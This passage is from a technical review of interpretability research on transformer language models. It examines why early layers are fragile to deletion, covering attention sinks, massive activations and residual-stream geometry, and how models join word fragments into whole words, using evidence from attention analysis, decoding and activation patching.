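An even spread would put 16% of the weight on the 16 preceding tokens. The first head puts twice that on them and still has almost the maximum mixing score. So early attention can be both diffuse and biased towards nearby tokens, and a layer can also contain some heads of each kind. The mixing score doesn't distinguish the second head from the third, a limitation that Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues acknowledge.

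The example also suggests why local attention declines with depth. In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts object that less attention to the previous five tokens might mean that the model draws on more distant or more varied context. Attention sinks could also explain the decline, because as heads move their weight to the first position, less remains for nearby tokens, even if the model isn't gathering distant context.

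Local attention isn't unique to the early layers either. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues also found heads that attend to the previous token in the last phase, particularly in models that encode position by rotating vectors inside attention, such as Llama and Pythia. No one thinks those late heads are joining the pieces of words. Attention weights show which tokens a head attends to. Connecting the head to detokenization also requires examining what it copies and how the model uses that information.

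### A first half that builds and a second half that adjusts

Csordás and colleagues worked mainly with Llama 3.1 70B, usually on ten maths word problems, and checked their main results on other Llama and Qwen models, adding OLMo 2 in the NeurIPS version. They first measured how large each layer's contribution is relative to the residual stream it enters. This ratio was fairly constant through the first half of the model, dropped sharply around the middle, especially for attention, and rose again in the last few layers.

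They also computed the cosine similarity between each contribution and the stream. It was near zero at the first layer, which they interpret as new information arriving from neighbouring tokens. After a short positive phase, it was mostly negative for the rest of the first half, which they read as erasure. It turned positive at the middle, as if later layers were strengthening what was already there. They acknowledge that this reading is loose. If a layer adds a new feature of length 1 and removes 0.1 from an existing one, the cosine is about −0.1, even though the layer added far more than it removed.

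Their skipping experiments give firmer evidence. Skipping a layer in the second half had little effect on what later layers contributed, but it affected the prediction at the current position about as much as skipping an earlier layer did. Skipping a late layer only at earlier positions hardly affected later positions, except for a few layers at the very top. Late layers thus seem to adjust the prediction at the current position and compute little that other layers or later tokens use.

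This is a good reason to expect swaps to be safe in the second half, because a swap does damage through the interaction between the two layers. It also supports the boundary at the midpoint with evidence from interventions, whereas Lad and colleagues relied mostly on probes and readouts.

Another intervention gives less support to the idea that the model uses its input tokens only in the first few layers. Csordás and colleagues replaced one token's vector after a given layer with an average vector and measured how much the answer changed. In an arithmetic question for Llama 3.1 8B, all the tokens mattered until the middle of the model, so layers well past the proposed detokenization stage were still using information from those positions. But the replacement removes everything at the position, including any features added since the embedding, so the result doesn't show that those layers still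 depended on the token's raw identity.

They also trained linear maps to predict the residual stream of Qwen 2.5 14B from that of the much shallower Qwen 2.5 1.5B. Layers at the same relative depth matched best, which suggests that the deeper model spreads similar work over more layers. This supports giving stage boundaries as percentages of depth, at least within a model family.

The second half may be weak mainly because of how models are trained. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) found that Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters underuse their depth, including versions trained to follow instructions or to reason at length. By contrast, *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* reports that models use their depth more effectively if researchers gradually insert layers in the middle during training. The stage boundaries found in ordinary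 models may therefore not hold for models whose layers were added in another way.

### One running prediction

In its strongest form, iterative inference is a rival to separate stages, because every layer just makes a small correction to one running prediction. Let L(x) be the loss if the model made its prediction directly from the stream x. For a small contribution f(x),

L(x + f(x)) ≈ L(x) + ∇L(x) · f(x)

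where ∇L(x) is the gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest. If every layer improves the prediction, the last term should be negative at every depth.

The second half of the model fits this view well, since the intermediate predictions move steadily towards the final one and the layers hardly depend on one another. The first half doesn't fit it, at least if the running prediction has to be readable by a lens. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues saw little or no improvement in multiple-choice accuracy in the first half, while probes for other features improved. A weaker version of the view is still tenable, in which early layers repeatedly refine features rather than the prediction. In their swap experiments, Lad and colleagues found that neighbouring MLPs in the first half have similar outputs, which is some evidence for this version.

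*Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* offers a statistical argument for repeated refinement. It finds that the loss of language models falls in inverse proportion to their number of layers. Averaging would produce this pattern, because the average of M independent estimates has 1/M of the variance of a single one. According to the paper, most layers have similar functions and reduce error together, as an ensemble. They aren't interchangeable, though, since running the centre layer of Llama-2-7B in every middle slot reduced the model to guessing. The layers may contribute differently to the same estimate.

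Lad and colleagues present their stages as a way to combine the two views, gradual refinement and specialized components such as individual attention heads. The stages may have little to do with language. *Is One Layer Enough?* (2026) draws a parallel between the four stages and the layers of models that make predictions from tables of data, where there are no split words to join.

### Fuzzy boundaries and averaged tokens

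Lad and colleagues caution that the boundaries between their stages are fuzzy and that different tokens may follow different paths through the model. Their curves are averages over many tokens, which they say could hide effects on particular classes of token. Averaging can also make a sudden change look gradual. If the entropy falls from 10 bits to 2 at layer 10 for half of the tokens and at layer 20 for the others, the average between those layers is 6 bits, a value that no token has.

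Most tokens in ordinary English text are already whole words, such as "the", and need no joining. A rare word such as "shenanigans" is split into several tokens that the model has to join, so it may be at a different stage from "the" in the same layer. An average over all tokens mainly describes the whole words.

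## Ruling out other reasons why early layers are fragile

Deleting one of a model's first layers can ruin its predictions even if that layer doesn't combine tokens. Later layers may depend on the kind of vector that layer 0 produces, or an early layer may write the massive activation that many attention heads rely on. Early deletions may also do more harm because the residual stream is still small and the change passes through many later layers. Each of these problems would affect predictions after whole words as well as after words split into several tokens, so the average damage over all positions can't distinguish them from a failure of detokenization.

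### Layer 0 as part of the embedding

Deleting layer 0 is catastrophic, and Lad and colleagues infer from this that it is more an extension of the embedding than a normal layer. All the later layers were trained on residual streams that already contained layer 0's output, so deleting it gives them unfamiliar vectors.

In the 2024 version of their paper, they say this is especially true of Pythia, where the layer 0 MLP depends only on the current token. That point applies only to the MLP. Layer 0 as a whole also depends on earlier tokens, because its attention uses them in Pythia as in other models.

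Lad and colleagues conclude that deleting the layer leaves the rest of the network "blind to the immediate context" and throws it off distribution. Their argument supports only the second claim. Deleting an MLP that processes only the current token removes no information about context, and attention in layer 1 and above can still read neighbouring positions, although the vectors there are now off distribution.

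Two of Garcia's results suggest that unfamiliar input can do a lot of harm. Removing layers 1 and 2 from Qwen3-8B raised perplexity by 422.8%, but removing layers 1, 2 and 3 raised it by only 111.8%. If the damage came only from missing computation, removing another layer shouldn't have helped. Layer 3 apparently made the predictions worse when its input lacked the contributions of layers 1 and 2.

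The extended embedding may also cover more than one layer. In GPT-2 Medium, removing layer 3 raised perplexity by 5.3%, about as much as removing a middle layer, but removing layers 2 and 3 together raised it by 63.2%. Apparently one of the two layers can make up for the loss of the other, so self-repair may hide the importance of early layers too.

One could test whether layer 0 acts as an embedding by replacing its contribution with its average for each vocabulary entry, rather than deleting it. If the model recovered, most of the damage from deletion would come from losing the token-specific part, and the model could manage without any joining of tokens that layer 0 does. If the model still collapsed, the loss of information from context would be a more likely cause, though an average can also be an unusual vector that disrupts later layers. Computing a reliable average for rare tokens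 would take a lot of text.

Pythia allows a cleaner test that doesn't use averages. Deleting only the attention in layer 0 leaves x + MLP(x), which depends only on the current token. Lad and colleagues also deleted attention and the MLP separately, but they base their argument for an extended embedding on deleting whole layers, which doesn't separate the effects of the two parts. Garcia also deletes whole layers.

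### How an early layer creates an attention sink

Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, traced the massive activation at the first position to the MLPs of one or two early layers, which make a few entries of the vector enormous. In Llama 2 7B, the MLP's output at each affected entry k is approximately

output_k ≈ λ_k (s · h)² = λ_k d cos²(s, h)

Here h is the normalized input, which has d = 4,096 entries and length √d. The unit vector s is the direction that all the affected entries share, and λ_k is a large constant. If h points in a random direction, the squared cosine of the angle between h and s averages 1/d, so the output averages λ_k. If h points exactly along s, the output is 4,096 times that average.

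The vector at the first position reliably points close to s because that position can attend only to itself. Attention there applies the same linear map in every text, which turns the vector towards s. In seven Llama and Qwen models, more than 98% of vocabulary entries produced a massive activation when they came first, but rarely elsewhere. The main exceptions are full stops and line breaks. Early attention heads at those positions mostly attend to the token itself, so the positions behave much like the first one.

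Normalization then makes the vector nearly constant. The vectors (1000, 3, −2, 1) and (1000, −1, 4, 2) differ in most of their entries, but after division by their lengths both are very close to (1, 0, 0, 0). Every later attention head receives almost the same vector at the first position, whatever the text. A head can learn to put its attention weight there when the other positions hold nothing useful to copy, because it copies little from the first position.

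Removing the massive activation could make these heads active at the wrong time. Suppose a head gives 0.9 of its attention to the first position and 0.1 in total to the other tokens. Softmax makes attention weights sum to 1, so if the first position's score drops far enough, the other weights grow about tenfold. The head then copies about ten times as much from tokens that had received little attention. This could happen in many heads in every later layer, at positions unrelated to split words.

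### What happens when the sink is gone

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues removed the massive activation from Llama 3 8B by setting the output of the layer 0 MLP to zero at the first position only. The sink rate is the share of heads in a layer whose average attention to the first position is at least 0.3. It fell from between 0.85 and 1.0 to zero at every depth. The vector at the first position, normally at least a hundred times as long as the others, stayed within twice their length.

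Deleting all of layer 0 removes the same MLP output, so in this model the deletion probably removes both the attention sinks and anything the layer does for split words. A sweep would then combine the two effects in a single bar.

Pythia 410M and Qwen2 7B, by contrast, build up the massive activation in more than one stage, and removing a single stage only partly reduced its effects. To remove them fully, Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues had to change layers 0 and 5 to 7 in Pythia, and layers 3 and 4 in Qwen2. They also mention models in which sinks persisted after the intervention. Deleting one layer won't always remove the sinks, so losing them can't explain the collapse at layer 0 in every model.

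The sink rate describes the model's internal state, not damage to its predictions. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, come closer to measuring that damage. In an instruction-tuned version of Qwen3-4B, they set the first position's input to attention to zero in every layer from the one where the massive activation appears onward. All the layers still ran, and the other positions kept their own inputs.

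| Test | Fine-tuned model | First position masked | Fine-tuned with the mask in place |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 53.8% | 27.7% | 52.4% |
| PIQA (physical common sense) | 80.3% | 49.4% | 77.2% |
| ARC-Challenge (science questions) | 86.7% | 29.7% | 85.1% |

The masked model scored close to guessing, which is 50% on PIQA and 25% on the other two benchmarks. So a model can collapse even if it keeps every layer and loses the signal from only one position. Fine-tuning with the mask in place restored most of the performance, which suggests that the first position held little the model needed and that the damage came mainly from the model's learned dependence on it.

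Shi and colleagues masked the first position in just one layer of a version fine-tuned on maths, and its score on Math500, a set of competition problems, fell only from 43.0% to 38.3%. The comparison is rough because the tests and training data differ, but it fits the idea that losing the sink is tolerable in one layer and not in all later layers. Deleting the layer that creates the sink affects the heads in every later layer, while deleting a layer that merely uses it affects that layer's own heads. This would make the early layer that creates the sink fragile even if it had no part in joining tokens.

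A few weights may be enough to cause the collapse. In the MLPs that create massive activations, Sun, Canziani and colleagues found unusually large entries in the output matrix. They connect these entries to what Yu and colleagues (2024) named "super weights", which can produce massive activations. They also cite Oh, Shin and Oh (2024), who found that performance collapses when the "massive weights" tied to these activations are disturbed. If a deleted layer contains such weights, the damage may be very weak evidence of what the rest of the layer does.

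### Comparing emergence layers with removal costs

If massive activations contribute to early fragility, removing the layer that creates them should cause unusually large damage. This is harder to check because papers number layers differently. Sun, Canziani and colleagues count attention and the MLP as separate blocks and start at 1, so block 14 is the MLP of the seventh layer, or layer 6 when counting from zero. Shi and colleagues number whole layers, and their layer numbers agree with the block numbers if they also start at 1.

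| Model | Block that creates the massive activation | Layer, counted from zero | Number in Shi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 4 | 1 | not listed |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8 and 10 | 3 and 4 | 4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 14 | 6 | 7 |

In Llama 2 7B, the massive activation arises in layer 1, which is also where Busigin and Pinter found the most important transfer between the two pieces of a split word. Deleting that layer would disrupt both.

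Qwen3-8B is the most useful case because Garcia removed several of its layers one at a time and measured how much worse the model performed each time. The next table includes how many layers come after the removed one.

| Model | Layer removed | Increase in perplexity | Later layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 1 | 23.0% | 34 |
| Qwen3-8B | 6 | 73.9% | 29 |
| Qwen3-8B | 7 | 9.6% | 28 |
| Qwen3-8B | 10 | 6.6% | 25 |
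| Qwen3-8B | 17 | 2.5% | 18 |
| Qwen3-8B | 32 | 11.2% | 3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2 | 24.1% | 29 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3 | 20.2% | 28 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11 | 9.2% | 20 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25 | 9.2% | 6 |

These are only the layers that various pruning methods picked, and they don't include layer 0. But in Qwen3-8B, the layer whose removal does the most damage is the one that creates the model's massive activation. Removing the next layer does about an eighth as much damage.

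Layer 6 also stands out in Garcia's replacement tests. Of the 35 neighbouring pairs in Qwen3-8B, three (layers 0 and 1, 5 and 6, and 6 and 7) gave a non-finite KL divergence in one direction. This can happen when the altered model's probability for a plausible token rounds to zero, or when numbers become too large for the number format. Running layer 6 twice, or not at all, might well have this effect.

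Without the evidence about massive activations, layer 6 could easily be mistaken for a layer that joins tokens, because it lies about a sixth of the way through the model, well within the range where Busigin and Pinter place detokenization. The loss of the massive activation may be why removing layer 6 does so much damage, but this is still a conjecture, because the evidence shows only that the two occur at the same layer.

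One reason for doubt is that removing layer 6 from Qwen3-8B does only moderate damage. Perplexity rises from 12.09 to 21.07, whereas masking the first position in Qwen3-4B reduced some scores to the level of guessing. Another result from Shi and colleagues may explain the difference. When they removed only the MLP from the layer where Qwen3-4B's massive activation emerges, large values still appeared at the first position, then faded in deeper layers. If Qwen3-8B behaves the same way, removing layer 6 would weaken the sink but not eliminate it, which would fit the moderate damage.

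A direct test would delete layer 6 at every position except the first:

x_next(i) = x(i) + f(x)(i) if i is the first position

x_next(i) = x(i) at all other positions

The first position attends only to itself, so its vector never depends on the rest of the text. Deleting layer 6 everywhere except at the first position would therefore leave the massive activation there exactly as it is in the intact model, at every later depth. The test would also have to keep the layer at any full stops and line breaks that have massive activations of their own. If the damage fell from 73.9% to something near the 9.6% for layer 7, massive activations would account for most of the difference. If the damage hardly changed, the cause would have to be something layer 6 does at ordinary positions, possibly joining tokens.

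Conversely, deleting the layer at only the first position would measure the damage from the lost sink alone. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues did nearly this in Llama 3 8B, but they removed only the MLP and reported the effect on sinks and vectors. Recording the KL divergence in the same runs would show how much of the damage at layer 0 is due to the missing sink. Lad and colleagues deleted layers at all positions, as did Garcia, so their results combine the two kinds of damage.

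For the newer Llama models, it isn't clear which layer to test. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues prevented the massive activation in Llama 3 8B by changing layer 0, but Shi and colleagues list layer 6 for Llama 3.1 8B and layer 7 for its instruction-tuned version (5 and 6 when counting from zero). The models are different releases, and the two papers may also define the layer differently. Shi and colleagues look for a sudden jump over the previous layer, so they could miss an earlier, smaller rise.

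Garcia's measurements for Llama-3.1-8B can't settle this, because they don't include separate removals of layers 0, 5 or 6. If the separate effects of removing layers 2 and 3 multiplied, removing both would cause an increase of only about 49%, far below the 489.5% for removing layers 2, 3 and 5 together. The rest could come from losing layer 5 and its massive activation, or from losing several early layers at once, as in GPT-2 Medium.

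### A small stream and many later layers

Early deletions may also be more harmful because of simple geometry. Suppose the embedding has length 1 and every layer adds a vector of length 1, perpendicular to everything before it. The stream that enters layer n then has length √(n + 1), and the stream that leaves it has length √(n + 2). The angle θ between the normal stream and the stream without layer n is given by

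cos θ = √(n + 1) / √(n + 2)

Deleting layer 0 rotates the next layer's input by 45 degrees. For layers 1, 6 and 24, the angles are about 35, 21 and 11 degrees. Each layer normalizes its input, so its output depends on this change of direction and not on the smaller length. The output stays about the same size, so when the residual stream's length is small, the output computed from the wrong input makes up a larger share of the stream. This can happen more often when more layers follow the deleted one.

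Geometry therefore predicts the most damage at layer 0 and a steady decline from there. It could explain part of the collapse at layer 0, but it doesn't explain the pattern of damage across layers in Qwen3-8B. Removing layer 6 does over three times as much damage as removing layer 1, although it should turn the stream less and the change passes through fewer layers. Removing layer 6 and removing layer 7 do very different amounts of damage, although almost the same number of layers follow each. Removing layer 32 also does more damage than removing layer 17, although only three layers come after layer 32.

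Layer 2 of Llama-3.1-8B is more direct evidence against a purely geometric explanation. Removing this layer substantially worsens the model's performance even though, by block influence, it changes the stream's direction less than any other layer. But block influence is an average over positions, so it could miss a large change at a few important ones.

The assumption that the residual stream grows while layers' contributions stay the same size may also be wrong. Csordás and colleagues found that the ratio between the two stays fairly constant through the first half of Llama 3.1 70B. If so, deleting any layer in that half would disturb the next layer by a similar amount, and relative size couldn't explain why deleting one of the first few does so much more damage.

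To test the role of size, one could extend Tao and colleagues' comparison of deletions at equal size to layer 0, which they left out. Gemma 7B offers another test. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found that its token vectors are already very long when they enter the first layer, which they attribute to the embedding. The model then keeps the first token's vector long and shortens the others, whereas most models lengthen the first. If early layers are fragile mainly because the stream is small, Gemma should tolerate early deletions better than models that start with short vectors.

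### Whether sinks also explain the tolerant middle

Attention sinks might explain the middle of the damage curve as well as its start. Heads that attend to the first position add little to the residual stream, so deleting a layer with many such heads removes little attention output. Swapping two such layers should also do little damage, because these heads don't depend on the neighbouring layer's output and contribute little to its input.

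Attention sinks can be only part of the explanation. The MLPs in those layers still run at every position, and deleting a layer removes them too. The sink rate also overstates how idle the heads are, since a head counts toward it once the first position receives 30% of its attention on average, and the other 70% may still go to useful tokens. Residual networks for images also tolerate the loss of most single layers, although they have no attention. Sinks therefore aren't necessary for middle layers to tolerate deletion, though they may increase the tolerance.

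If they do, the damage should depend on the text. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues compared prompts that produced strong and weak sinks in Pythia 410M. The sinks differed mainly in the middle and last layers, while the spread of attention in early layers hardly changed. Some heads are idle on most prompts and active on particular ones. Deleting a middle layer should then do more damage on prompts with weak sinks. Researchers could check this by sorting the texts in an ordinary sweep by sink strength. Averaging over a large body of text would hide such a difference, and could make the middle layers look more dispensable than they are for the texts that use those heads.

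### Training models without sinks or massive activations

Sweeps on models that never developed massive activations or sinks would be a broader test. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained many variants of a 32-layer model with the Llama design and about seven billion parameters, each on at least 100 billion tokens. They could suppress massive activations and sinks separately without making the models noticeably worse at predicting text. Four of the variants would make a useful comparison. The sink ratio in the table is the share of attention heads that give more than 30% of their attention, on average, to a single position in the first half of a short text.

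| Training variant | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard design | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Each part's output normalized; input normalized only for queries and keys | 10.0 | 42.0% | 92 |
| Loss measured only at positions 2,048 to 6,144 | 10.0 | 5.8% | 30,634 |
| Learned gate on attention, controlled by the current vector | 10.0 | 4.5% | 202 |

A head calculates its attention scores from vectors called queries and keys. The gate lets the model reduce a head's output directly, so the head can now have little effect without using a sink.

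Sun, Canziani and colleagues report perplexity, sinks and activation sizes for these models, but not deletion sweeps. If massive activations make an early layer fragile, a deletion sweep of the standard model should show a peak at the layer where they arise, and sweeps of the second and fourth variants should not. If the loss of attention sinks makes the layer fragile, the third variant should lack the peak too, even though its activations are enormous. If all four models collapse when layer 0 is deleted, neither is the main cause, and the extended embedding, the small stream and detokenization remain as candidates.

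These models are less suitable for testing why middle layers tolerate deletion. A closed gate makes a head idle just as a sink does, so the model with gates might tolerate losing a middle layer for much the same reason as the standard model. The third variant would be more informative because it has few sinks and no gates. But it was trained only on the loss at late positions, so any test would have to use long texts and measure the damage at those positions.

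## Finding where split words are joined

A more direct way to test for joining than deleting layers is to examine the last fragment of a split word, where the model can combine all the pieces. The weakest tests of this kind only record where attention goes, while the strongest copy activations from one run of the model into another and measure what changes.

### Heads that attend to earlier fragments

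Early attention favours nearby tokens for both split words and single-token words. Kaplan and colleagues measured the difference between the two in Llama-2-7B, using 5,571 two-token words from Wikipedia text. In the first two or three layers, the second token of a split word attended to the first much more than a single-token word attended to the token before it. In later layers, attention within split words fell by up to 90%, to below the level for single-token words.

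Lad and colleagues looked for individual heads responsible for this pattern. They compared 16-token inputs whose last four tokens spelled one word, such as "shenanigans" or "circumnavigate", with inputs that did not end in such a word. In head 5 of layer 2 in Pythia 2.8B, the last token of a word attended most strongly to the word's first token. This did not happen with the other inputs. They call the head a subjoiner head and present it as one of many possible mechanisms.

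A high attention weight does not guarantee that a head copies much, because the vector it copies may be small. Ferrando and Voita (2024), in *Information Flow Routes*, therefore measured contributions instead of weights. The stream after attention is a sum y of several vectors, and they score each vector z by how close it comes to that sum:

proximity(z) = max( |y| − |z − y|, 0 )

importance(z) = proximity(z) / (sum of all the proximities)

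Here |v| is the sum of the absolute values of the entries of v. In the toy example from the first section, the stream at "or" was (0, 1), and a head added (1.5, 0) from "_po" and (0, 0.25) from "or" itself, which changed the stream to (1.5, 1.25). The importance is 0.55 for the vector from "_po", 0.36 for the old stream and 0.09 for the vector from "or", so about 86% of the head's influence comes from "_po".

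Ferrando and Voita then set two conditions for a "subword merging" head, each of which must hold in at least 70% of cases. At later pieces of a word, more than half of the head's influence must come from earlier pieces of the same word. At the first piece, the head must contribute almost nothing, which excludes heads that always copy the previous token. They ran 1,000 sentences of web text through Llama-2-7B and found merging heads in the lower layers, where they were among the most important heads. Heads that always copy the previous token were important too, and they can also carry word fragments.

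A merging head has to distinguish "or" in "poor" from a token that starts a new word. That may be easy in Llama 2, because tokens that start a word usually include the preceding space and "or" in "poor" doesn't. Unlike deletion, the method removes nothing, so self-repair can't hide an important head. But a large contribution to the residual stream at "or" doesn't show that later layers use it to build "poor".

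### Reading attention from the weights alone

Kamoda and colleagues avoided choosing example texts altogether. They studied the first attention layer of GPT-2 Small, whose input at each position is a token embedding e plus a position vector p. Leaving out terms that don't affect the attention weights, the score that position i gives to an earlier position j is

score(i, j) = (e_i + p_i) W (e_j + p_j)ᵀ / (σ_i σ_j) + b (e_j + p_j)ᵀ / σ_j

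The matrix W and the vector b come from the head's weights, and σ is the standard deviation that normalization divides by. Multiplying this out gives six terms. The term with e_i W e_jᵀ compares the two tokens and does not depend on their positions, apart from a small effect of position on σ. It can be calculated for every pair of vocabulary entries without running the model.

For "iens", this term in head 7 is highest for "_sap" and second highest for "Al", out of 50,257 tokens. The pairs spell "sapiens" and "Aliens". For "_Jackson", the top three are "_Peter", "_Jesse" and "_Michael". Kamoda and colleagues then tested more broadly whether each head gives high scores to tokens that often precede the current one in a large collection of web text. They used AUROC, a measure of ranking quality on which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Head 7 averaged 0.88, while four of the twelve heads were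 below 0.5. One of those four, head 1, gives its highest scores to copies of the current token, which does not help join "sap" to "iens".

Together, the terms that depend only on position concentrate attention on the last few tokens. One rises steadily towards the current position, and another rises and falls like a wave. The researchers found a similar pattern in real text when they measured head 7's attention from position 500.

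GPT-2 Small thus has a head in layer 0 that attends more to tokens that are both nearby and likely to pair with the current one. However, frequent pairs include ordinary neighbours such as "of the", which need no joining, so an AUROC of 0.88 doesn't show that the head specializes in word fragments. The calculation also covers only where the head attends, not what it copies. Kamoda and colleagues also note that they analyse only the first layer and can't explain how the model switches this attention off at words that are already whole.

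### Decoding the whole word from its last piece

Kaplan and colleagues tested in two ways whether the last fragment's vector is enough to identify the whole word. They worked mainly with Llama-2-7B and found similar trends in three other models.

They first took words that have their own token and split them artificially, for example "cats" into "ca" and "ts". They gave the model up to five fragments after 100 tokens of ordinary text. At every layer, they compared the vector at the last fragment with the model's input embeddings and counted a success if the closest one was the original word. This variant of the logit lens uses the input embeddings instead of the output matrix because the aim is to identify the word the position already represents.

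Real multi-token words have no embedding of their own to compare with, so the researchers tested them with Patchscopes, which copies an internal vector into a new prompt. The prompt was an instruction to repeat a word twice, with the copied vector in the word's place. The test succeeded if the model wrote out all the tokens of the original word.

| Words | Method | Best layers | Success there | Success in at least one layer |
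|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-token words, artificially split | Closest input embedding | About 15 | Over 80% | 93.2% |
| Single-token words, split by a typo | Closest input embedding | About 15 | About 40% | 66% |
| Real multi-token words | Patchscopes | 5 to 7 | 64% | 77.4% |

The gap between layers 5 and 15 probably comes more from the methods than from the words. The first method is strict, because it succeeds only once the vector is more similar to the whole word's embedding than to any other. Patchscopes feeds the vector in at the bottom of the model, so it passes through all the layers again. A vector from layer 5 might contain "un", "h" and "appiness" in a half-joined form, and the second run might finish joining them. Success at layer 5 therefore shows that the last position holds enough information to identify the word, but the joining could still be incomplete.

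Patchscopes never recovered 22.6% of real words, and this failure is also hard to interpret. Kaplan and colleagues suggest that the model may have no internal entry for these words. The model might also represent them in a form that it can't decode when Patchscopes inserts the vector at the wrong layer.

They also tested when the model can tell words from nonwords. They took 10,000 real words of two to four tokens and made nonwords by shuffling the fragments, keeping typical endings such as "ing" at the end. A classifier labelled each vector by its four nearest neighbours. It performed close to chance in the first few layers, improved quickly between layers 2 and 6, and peaked at 89% at layer 13. With vectors from the second-to-last fragment, where the word is still incomplete, it reached only 61%, so common sequences of fragments can't explain most of the result.

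Kaplan and colleagues also tested the effect of removing some MLP contributions. They split words such as "eating" into "eat" and "ing" and looked for MLP contributions at "ing" whose closest match was the whole word. These came from about 5% of the layers, or one or two of the 32. With them removed, the whole word could be decoded 18% of the time, down from 85%. Removing the same number of random MLP contributions had little effect.

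That test is partly circular, because it removes vectors that point towards a word's embedding and then measures how close the result is to that embedding. A follow-up avoids this problem by asking the model for the capitals of countries whose names had been artificially split. The model answered 88% correctly with no removal, 74% after random removals and 41% after the targeted ones. The MLP contributions that resemble the whole word clearly affect how well the model can use that word.

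### Running the same word whole and split

Decoding shows what a vector contains at a given depth, but not how the information got there. Busigin and Pinter designed their experiments to separate attention's transfer of information from the MLP's combination of it. They took 8,933 English words that have their own token in Llama-2-7B and ran each word both as a single token and as a pair of fragments, with only a start-of-text marker before it.

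Their measure of success, *canonicity*, is the cosine similarity between the two runs near the end of the model. For "poor" it is

canonicity = cos( vector at "or" after layer 30, vector at "_poor" after layer 30 )

The similarity of the vectors tracked the similarity of the next-token predictions best at layer 30, the second-to-last layer. When the model receives "shown" as "_show" and "n", it fails to join the pieces, and its first choice for the next token is "ights", as if "n" were the start of "nights".

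Busigin and Pinter then paired splits that succeed with splits that fail. The two splits in a pair share one of their tokens:

| Shared token | Successful split | Failed split | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last | "_po" + "or" (0.91) | "_err" + "or" (0.48) | 6,409 |
| First | "folder", starting with "fo" (0.94) | "food", starting with "fo" (0.51) | 6,254 |

The numbers in brackets are canonicities. In the first kind of pair, both runs start with the same vector at "or", so any later difference at that position must come from the first fragment through attention. In the second kind, the first fragment is the same in both runs, so the difference must come from the second.

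### Moving "poor" into a run of "error"

To locate the transfer, Busigin and Pinter ran "_err" and "or" through the model but replaced one component's output at "or" with the output recorded from "_po" and "or". If that component carries the relevant information about the first fragment, the final vector should move towards "poor", even though the input still spells "error". They measured how far it moved by

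gap closed = (patched − failed) / (successful − failed)

where each term is an average similarity to the whole word from the successful run. With attention in layer 1 patched, the similarities were 0.69 (patched), 0.44 (failed) and 0.91 (successful), so the patch closed 0.25 / 0.47, or 53% of the gap. Patching any component in layer 0 had no effect, and no single component in a later layer closed as much. The MLPs did less in these pairs, with a maximum of 28% at layer 2.

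The patch also raised how often the failed split led to the same first prediction as the successful word, from 3.5% to 27.6% of cases. The successful split itself reached 60.4%. Patching in the attention output from an unrelated word gave only 3.9%, so the effect depends on which word the vector comes from.

When the two words shared their first token, patching attention in layer 1 closed only 1% of the gap. The outputs of layer 1 attention were already nearly identical in the two runs, with an average cosine similarity of 0.95, so the patch changed little. The small effect therefore doesn't show that "folder" needs no attention. The MLP outputs did differ, and patching them in layer 1 closed 53% of the gap, far more than patching any other component.

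Busigin and Pinter conclude that attention delivers a signal about the first fragment and the MLP combines it with the second. The evidence for the first step is stronger. The MLP's output in the run of "folder" also depends on the second fragment, so copying it into the run of "food" may bring in only information about that fragment. However, the layer 0 MLP also has access to the second fragment, and patching it didn't produce a meaningful reconstruction. A better control would take the layer 1 MLP's output from another word with the same last fragment but a different beginning. If patching in that output closed much less than 53% of the gap, the output from "folder" would have to contain something specific to that word.

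Most of the signal goes through three of the 32 attention heads in layer 1. Patching head 27 alone closed 17% of the gap, and patching heads 24, 27 and 28 together closed 39%. The effect came mainly from the content they copied from the first fragment, since patching their attention patterns made almost no difference. The output of the three heads has an average cosine similarity of only 0.053 with the embedding of the whole word, so attention doesn't produce a finished representation of the word.

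### Checking that the effect is specific to split words

Attention in layer 1 also carries information between ordinary words, so Busigin and Pinter repeated the patch on 1,000 two-word sequences, such as "the cat" and "a cat", which share the last word and need no joining. No single token represents "the cat", so they measured similarity to the vector from the successful or source run instead of canonicity, and recalculated the result for split words using this measure. Patching layer 1 attention closed 50.8% of the gap for split words and 6.2% for ordinary word pairs.

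The eightfold difference is good evidence that layer 1 doesn't simply make this transfer at every token. But "the" barely changes the meaning of "cat", so this is an easy contrast. Phrases such as "Peter Jackson" or "social security" would be a harder test, because the second word depends much more on the first. A result near 50% would mean that the same step also joins names and compounds, while a result near 6% would mean that the broader definition of detokenization covers at least two different processes.

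### Words with more than two fragments

For longer words, Busigin and Pinter tested how early the last fragment's vector contains enough information to reconstruct the word. They copied the entire vector from the successful run into the failed one and found the first layer where this closed 80% of the gap. That was layer 2 for two-token words, layer 5 for three-token words and layer 6, about a fifth of the way through the model, for six-token words.

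Information from the first fragment sometimes reaches the last position in steps, through the fragments between them. In a five-token word, replacing the vector at a middle fragment with one from the failed run reduced canonicity at the end of the word. Each middle position mattered only during a window of two or three layers, and the window moved about one layer deeper with each position. The middle fragments also partly compensate for one another, since disturbing all of them at once did up to 1.6 times as much damage as the separate disturbances added together.

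Ordinary text contains words of all these lengths, so even a single model does not join every word at the same depth.

### The spread across twelve models

Busigin and Pinter repeated the tests on eleven more models and found the same two steps in each, at depths that varied with how the model encodes position. *Rotary* encoding rotates the vectors inside attention so that scores depend on the distance between tokens. ALiBi lowers each score in proportion to that distance. GPT-2 and similar models use learned absolute positions, the vectors p in the attention formula above.

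| Position encoding | Models | Gap closed after layer 1 | Layer reaching 80%, two tokens | Layer reaching 80%, four tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotary | Llama-2-7B, Gemma-2-2B, GPT-J-6B, three Pythia models | 52–83% | 1 to 3 | 5 or 6 |
| ALiBi | BLOOM-7B1 | 51% | 5 | 17 |
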